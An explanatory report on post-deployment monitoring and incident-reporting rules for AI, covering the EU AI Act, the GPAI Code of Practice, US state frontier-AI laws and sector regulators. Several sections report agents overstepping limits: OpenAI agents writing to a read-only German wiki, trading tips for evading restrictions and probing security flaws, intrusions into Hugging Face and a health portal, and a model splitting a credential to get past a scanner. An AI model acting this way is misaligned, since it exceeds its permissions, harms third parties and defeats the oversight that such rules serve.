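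A developer could commit to conditions for a pause before anyone knows what it would lose by pausing, but a voluntary commitment can be withdrawn. Axios reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and rolled back that promise in February 2026.

### Reporting a user to the authorities

Sometimes the danger comes from a user, such as someone who describes plans to attack a school. A provider can ban the account, but the person can open another or use a different company's model. The remaining option is to tell the police, as Anthropic did before prosecutors charged a woman in Florida.

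Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated staff contact law enforcement, with management approval and according to criteria in the response plan. Their guide is about security incidents, in which the organisation is often the victim. Deciding whether to report a customer for what he typed is harder, because he may have committed no crime.

The main argument for reporting is that the provider may be the only one who has seen the warning. Police may also know things that the provider doesn't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A conversation that looks ambiguous on its own could be alarming alongside those facts.

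The main argument against reporting users is that it would affect many innocent people. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone. Reviewers pick out eight of those ten but also 2% of the others. The provider would then report about 208 people, 200 of whom would never have hurt anyone. Those 200 might include novelists and people describing violent thoughts because they want help. If users expect to be reported, some who need help will stop asking for it.

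Whether eight warnings justify 200 mistaken reports depends largely on what the police do. A conversation with a trained officer does far less harm than an armed search, and a warning prevents an attack only if the police can act on it. The country also matters, because a provider with users worldwide could expose people to governments that punish dissent.

A narrow rule would limit reports to credible threats against identifiable people that seem likely to be carried out soon. This would protect most innocent users but miss someone who plans for months without naming a date. For such cases, a provider could have a second, specially trained reviewer consider the whole account history instead of one flagged message. It should also record why it decided not to report someone, so that an outside auditor can later check whether the threshold was too high.

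## What does the EU AI Act require after deployment?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out who must monitor an AI system in use, what records they must keep and which incidents they must report. It covers any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties after deployment fall on providers of high-risk systems, on the deployers who use them, and on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Only the duties for general-purpose models clearly apply today.

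The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it covers a lender's credit-scoring model. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and would probably include a hospital's sepsis model. The shop's assistant is in neither group, so the Act doesn't require anyone to log its answers or report a wrong refund rule, but customers must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system.

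### Duties for high-risk systems

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of a credit-scoring model must decide for itself whether to log the applicant's data and the model version as well as the score.

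Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short to check a credit-scoring model against repayments, but banks must keep the logs under financial-services law.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance on a continuing basis, from deployers or elsewhere, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness. It must also write a monitoring plan. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, but the article doesn't specify how to measure performance, how often to measure it or how much decline is acceptable.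 The NIST workshops left much the same questions open.

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, which was supposed to answer some of these questions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement in July 2026, partly so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisations. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

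Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. If they identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that can't reach the provider must file the incident report itself.

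These rules would give a provider some of the information that it can't get from its own servers. But the provider also writes the instructions that largely determine what deployers look for. If the instructions cover missing alerts but not calibration, a hospital may follow them exactly and still miss the kind of decline that several of the clinical studies found.

The Omnibus removes one legal obstacle to finding discrimination. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. The article doesn't require deployers, such as employers, to look for bias.

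### When do these duties begin?

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. Many web pages still give 2 August 2026 as the start date for all of these duties.

| Duty | Article | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and log retention by providers | 12, 19 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
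| Monitoring, log-keeping and notices by deployers | 26 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports by providers | 72, 73 | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably the same dates as above |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 55 | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

The third row is uncertain because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they kept the Act's general start date. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that both articles became applicable to Annex I products on 2 August 2026. The change in the Act's wording offers some support for this conclusion. The original Act delayed the classification of Annex I products "and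 the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, and the new version omits the quoted phrase.

The arguments against this reading are stronger. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A monitoring plan is also meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. Under the amended Article 111, a system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start, as every high-risk system now on sale has, is subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably cover no systems before 2 December 2027, although only a court could settle the point. The Commission's guidance is due three months before that date, which suggests that legislators expected the same.

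Article 111 also allows a credit-scoring model launched in November 2027 to run unchanged for years without meeting any of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union included the exemption to give companies legal certainty about products already on sale. But an unchanged model can still get worse when conditions change, as the hospital-admission model did, so the exemption may cover some of the systems that most need monitoring.

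### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that an open licence doesn't exempt a provider from these duties, and that models released before August 2025 have a transition period. Under the Act, that period lasts until August 2027.

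The details of how to comply with Article 55 are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does.

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring. Signatories have to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, to find out whether its risks are still acceptable and whether the report they gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, needs updating. If a signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The Code suggests methods but doesn't make any one of them compulsory:

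- collecting users' feedback and offering anonymous reporting channels
- paying people who find flaws
- watching software repositories, forums and social media for patterns of use
- analysing logs in ways that protect privacy
- monitoring reasoning that the model writes but outsiders can't see

The developer of an open-weight model can't do the last two for copies that other people run.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than ones already assessed as safe are exempt. Evaluators get access to the model but not to records of how people use it, so they could test whether it gives dangerous advice but couldn't count how often it has done so. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers got summaries of real use but no special access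 to a model.

### Which incidents must a provider report?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

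A system that only gives advice can still cause a serious incident indirectly. For example, if recruiters follow a hiring program's biased scores, the resulting discrimination could be a serious incident, even if the program never rejects anyone itself. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.

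The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these requirements by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version, so the draft indicates its thinking but is not a settled interpretation.

The table compares the deadlines for a first report on a high-risk system, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, with those for general-purpose models under Commitment 9 of the Code.

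| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
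| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits, since Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Code has stricter follow-up rules, requiring updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years.

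A first report can also resolve the conflict between repairing a system and preserving evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. A provider that reports early can therefore start such work sooner.

Incident reports on high-risk systems normally go to the national authority that supervises products in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, they go to the AI Office instead if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and policing.

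The time limits start when the company becomes aware, which under the Code means aware that its model was involved. Time before detection doesn't count, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. Suppose OpenAI's agent had broken into an EU government's health portal instead of Australia's, and this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so its first report would have been due by 17 August.

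### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In spring 2026, thousands of AI agents began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a German-language site that programmers write together. Four researchers published an investigation on 4 September, and Reuters was the first to report the story, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* puts the number of messages at about 18,000.

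The agents were allowed to read the site but not write on it. They got around that restriction, stored results and left tips for later agents, including ways to avoid other restrictions. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. It isn't obvious from the Act's definition and the published facts that OpenAI had to send one.

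| Threshold | Does the wiki case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No such harm reported |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | No; the site is a reference work for programmers |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | None reported, though stolen personal data could have changed this |
| Serious harm to property | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Arguable, depending on which flaws the agents exploited and what they reached |

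Harm to property is doubtful because wiki edits can usually be reversed. Even if an administrator spent a minute restoring each of the 4,584 pages, the work would take about 76 hours. That would be an inconvenience to a volunteer site but hardly serious harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, likewise argues that the Act may not have required the report. OpenAI may have filed because it read the Code broadly, or as a precaution while the Commission was starting to use its new powers.

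The Code also refers to near misses, events that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. A report on a serious incident should include related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses, but the Code doesn't require a separate report for each near miss. A near miss can also be a reason for a company to reassess its safety framework. The wiki case may be best described as a near miss. Nine days after the last recorded edits to the wiki, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by the time it reported that intrusion, the wiki arguably belonged in the same report.

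Regnier declined to say when the Commission received the report on the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether it met any deadline. OpenAI plans to develop standards for when and how to disclose this kind of behaviour, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026).

### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and late that month it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission didn't name them, and a request doesn't imply that a company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the questions covered external testing and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

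The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions, though accounts differ on when it began doing so. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes requests that had been disclosed by mid-October, after the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the Commission sent specific questions about incidents on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

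She explained that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Some outlets already called the October requests an investigation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

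### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face and Claude intrusions happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both report that legal experts question whether the Commission's powers extend to such incidents.

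A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on the market. There is also some support for this reading in the Act, because the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape very well.

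The Commission's case is therefore stronger against a model that was already on the market at the time of the test, because the exclusion covers only work before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission might do better to argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the developer had failed to assess the risks of its internal research. That argument doesn't depend on whether the intrusion met the definition of a serious incident, but the developer could still answer that the exclusion protects the research itself.

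### Other objections

The reporting system depends on companies to find their own incidents, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that they miss some. She says the Act gives the EU sufficient tools, and the Omnibus has added more for products whose developer also built the model. The AI Office can inspect that company's premises and order it to keep any data needed to check compliance. Such an order could stop the company from routinely deleting evidence, but it would revive the privacy conflict over OpenAI's ChatGPT logs.

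Another objection is that the threshold for a serious incident leaves out small harms to many people, such as customers being told the wrong refund rules. But a much lower threshold would be unworkable. If a shop's AI assistant gets 1% of 5,000 daily conversations wrong, it makes about 18,000 mistakes a year, and 300 such shops would send the authorities more than five million reports. Regular totals by type of error would be more manageable, but the Act doesn't require anyone to report them.

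## What do regulators outside the EU expect?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, but only ones far worse than most of those in the previous sections. Older US rules for medical devices, banks and vehicles apply to more ordinary uses of AI. None of these rules would require the shop to report its wrong refund rule.

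### Three state laws on frontier developers

The California law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *S. 8828*, copies much of California's wording, as does Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

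In all three states, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
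| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Any frontier developer |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
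| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

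Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face the penalties in the table. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of annual revenue.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It is any of these:

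- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

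The last item excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

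The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion, so they could qualify only as deception. OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions and created administrator accounts before and during the Hugging Face intrusion, but the company could argue that they evaded its controls without deceiving it. OpenAI's long-horizon model fits the definition better, because it split a credential into two disguised pieces to get past a scanner. OpenAI would still have to decide whether that behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

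If the Hugging Face intrusion did qualify, California's deadline would have been 4 August, since OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, so either deadline would have been easy to meet. In the Medicare case, the more serious delay was in telling the victim. The state laws wouldn't have shortened it, because they require a report to the state but not to the organisation whose computers a model has entered.

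The state laws avoid the EU's dispute over models that aren't yet on the market. The reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders will learn little from them. Each state will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models above the threshold, so to conceal their identities the states may have to leave out most of what other developers could learn from.

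### What frontier developers must monitor

Under the three laws, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. The state can penalise the developer for breaking its own framework. None of the laws specifies which measurements a developer must take or how long it must keep a model's logs.

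This lets developers adopt better methods without waiting for legislators, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises to review every agent run breaks the law if it misses some, but it would comply if it promised to review only a 1% sample and did so. New York's office can write further rules, including on the information developers must provide after an incident.

Illinois will also require an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier-model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and not be paid based on the result. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. No similar rule requires it to keep the underlying logs, so an auditor might find a detailed monitoring plan but no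 record of what a model did, because the developer had deleted its API traffic after 30 days.

Employees may notice problems that the company's monitors miss or its managers ignore. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a substantial danger, and they require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists these protections as a difference from New York, which instead requires large developers to register. Such a channel might have helped at OpenAI, where an internal team saw some of the agents' early activity but the people who could have stopped it didn't grasp its importance.

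### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of harm from medical devices for decades. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

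Hospitals must also report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

These reports work better for a broken pump than for a predictive model that is slowly getting worse. A malfunction includes a failure to meet performance specifications, so drift could count, but only if somebody measures performance. The sepsis model in an earlier section caught 62% of cases. If that fell to 52%, the model would miss 48 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients instead of 38, and no single case would look like a malfunction because the model had always missed some. The FDA's public database of these reports also can't be used to calculate failure rates, for the same reasons as the AI incident databases.

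The FDA also has a procedure for models that change, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This works for a company that retrains its own sepsis model on recent patients, but less well for a device built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't plan for an update that the provider makes without warning.

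In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request imposed no duties, but it showed that the agency was still looking for methods. At the time, few of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a surveillance plan.

### Banks

US bank regulators have expected banks to monitor their models since 2011, when they issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for checks on a model's design, ongoing monitoring, and comparison of its predictions with actual outcomes. For example, a bank whose model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default would compare that figure with the share who did.

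On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve published the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

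The new approach leaves more decisions to each bank. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the guidance contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI. American Banker quotes the OCC as explaining that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that other AI models remain in scope. A bank therefore has federal guidance on monitoring its credit-scoring model but not on monitoring a generative chatbot that explains loans to customers.

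There is a practical case for the exclusion, because a chatbot's explanation of a loan seldom has a clear outcome to compare it with. Guidance that ignored this could lead banks to measure whatever is easiest. But banks already use these systems, and the exclusion leaves them to choose their own methods where the fewest tested methods exist. The regulators have promised a request for information on AI models, according to Protiviti, a consultancy.

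American Banker also cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This growth is weak evidence of how often the systems fail, because few people used generative AI in 2021 and even a modest number of later lawsuits would produce a large percentage increase.

### Automated vehicles

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports since June 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Since June 2025, the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, has been five days instead of one.

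Under the 30-second rule, a company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused a crash before reporting it, and it can't leave out crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. The state laws on frontier models, by contrast, often require a developer to judge whether its model contributed materially to a harm.

In June 2022 NHTSA published its first figures on driver assistance, which covered about ten months. Of 392 reported crashes, 273 involved Teslas. The regulator warned against using such counts to rank manufacturers, partly because they don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far people drive them. Another reason is that some manufacturers' cars transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint.

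Crash counts could be misleading if manufacturers learn of different shares of their crashes. In a hypothetical case, one manufacturer's cars have 1,000 crashes and it learns of 90% of them, so it reports 900. Another's have 2,000 and it learns of 10%, so it reports 200. The second manufacturer would look more than four times as safe even though its cars had twice as many crashes.

Crash reports are more useful for finding particular defects. NHTSA can look for crashes in similar circumstances, ask the manufacturer for more data and open an investigation. The order doesn't require companies to report how often their systems nearly caused a crash, or how their performance changes after a software update.

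### Federal agencies and voluntary commitments

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and then monitor its performance and possible harms. AI is high-impact if its outputs are a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind suppliers, but agencies can require them by contract to provide access to data and monitoring tools.

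The September 2026 White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it adds no monitoring duty that a regulator can enforce. NIST AI 800-4 isn't binding either.

### Rules in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

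China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The country's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so the monitoring is used for censorship as well as safety.

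The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators instead of a general AI law. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain, including AI software that counts as a device, have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Japan and Singapore have relied mainly on voluntary guidance for general-purpose AI, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties.

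The table compares the main rules that set a reporting trigger or an expectation of monitoring.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Log retention | Performance monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws on frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days or 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No period for model logs | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
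| FDA rules for devices | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Files on reported events for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | Depends on the device and the terms of its authorisation |
| US bank guidance | None | None | No prescribed period | Expected for conventional models; generative and agentic AI excluded |
| NHTSA crash order | A crash with the system in use in the previous 30 seconds | Five days for the most serious crashes | Covers crash reports, not routine logs | None directly |
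| China's rules | Discovery of illegal content | Promptly | Six months for network logs | Focused on unlawful content and use |

### Where the rules ask for more than current methods can deliver

It is difficult for developers to report harm promptly when they can't observe it. A frontier developer must report a death caused by loss of control of its model. But the death may happen at a company that runs the model on its own servers, and the three state laws don't require that company to tell the developer. Members of the public can report directly to the state, though they may not know which model was involved.

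As in the EU, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a short deadline doesn't guarantee a quick warning. If news of a death takes 40 days to reach the developer, the developer must tell New York by day 43 and California by day 55. Cutting the 40 days to ten would move California's date to day 25, while adopting New York's deadline would move it only to day 43. The FDA's requirement that hospitals notify manufacturers is a better model for speeding up reports than a shorter deadline.

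The duty to report deception has a different weakness. Developers will tend to report the models that are bad at deceiving, since a model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it. If a company reports nothing, its model may be honest or good at deceiving, or its monitoring may be poor, and the state can't tell which from the lack of reports.

Even with perfect detection, it would be hard to show that the risk had "materially increased". Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in one run in 100,000, and an update doubles that rate. The developer would need about a million runs to reliably distinguish the two rates, and would expect 20 attempts in those runs instead of ten. The developer would then have to estimate how much the extra attempts raised the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Two developers with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether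 to report.

Some harms also can't be classified from logs alone. Under the state laws, a risk isn't catastrophic if it comes from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. If someone used a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, the developer could retrieve the conversation, but it would also have to search textbooks, websites and papers for similar advice. Specialists would need to do this, and they may disagree about what counts as similar.

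The published frameworks also depend on knowledge that is still missing. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The paper leaves monitoring and incident reporting for later work, so its findings apply more to the frameworks as a whole than to those two parts.

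A 72-hour deadline is more realistic than it may look, because the first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. A full explanation can take months, and even the date can be uncertain, as it was for the Hugging Face intrusion. All three states allow a developer to amend its report later, but none sets a deadline for a final report.

Companies may also struggle to work out where to send a report. An attendee at the NIST workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability. One incident could require reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU. The three state laws let developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, if one exists and the state recognises it. New York would still want copies of the reports, and Illinois would recognise only a federal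 rule that also required independent audits.

A reporting trigger modelled on the crash order would be easier to apply to AI agents. A state could require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, whatever the damage and whether or not the agent deceived anyone. All four series of intrusions in 2026 would have qualified, and no developer would have had to estimate the risk of catastrophe first. This rule would produce more reports of trivial events, and the state would need staff to sort them. It would still depend on someone noticing the intrusion, which took weeks or months in three of the four cases.
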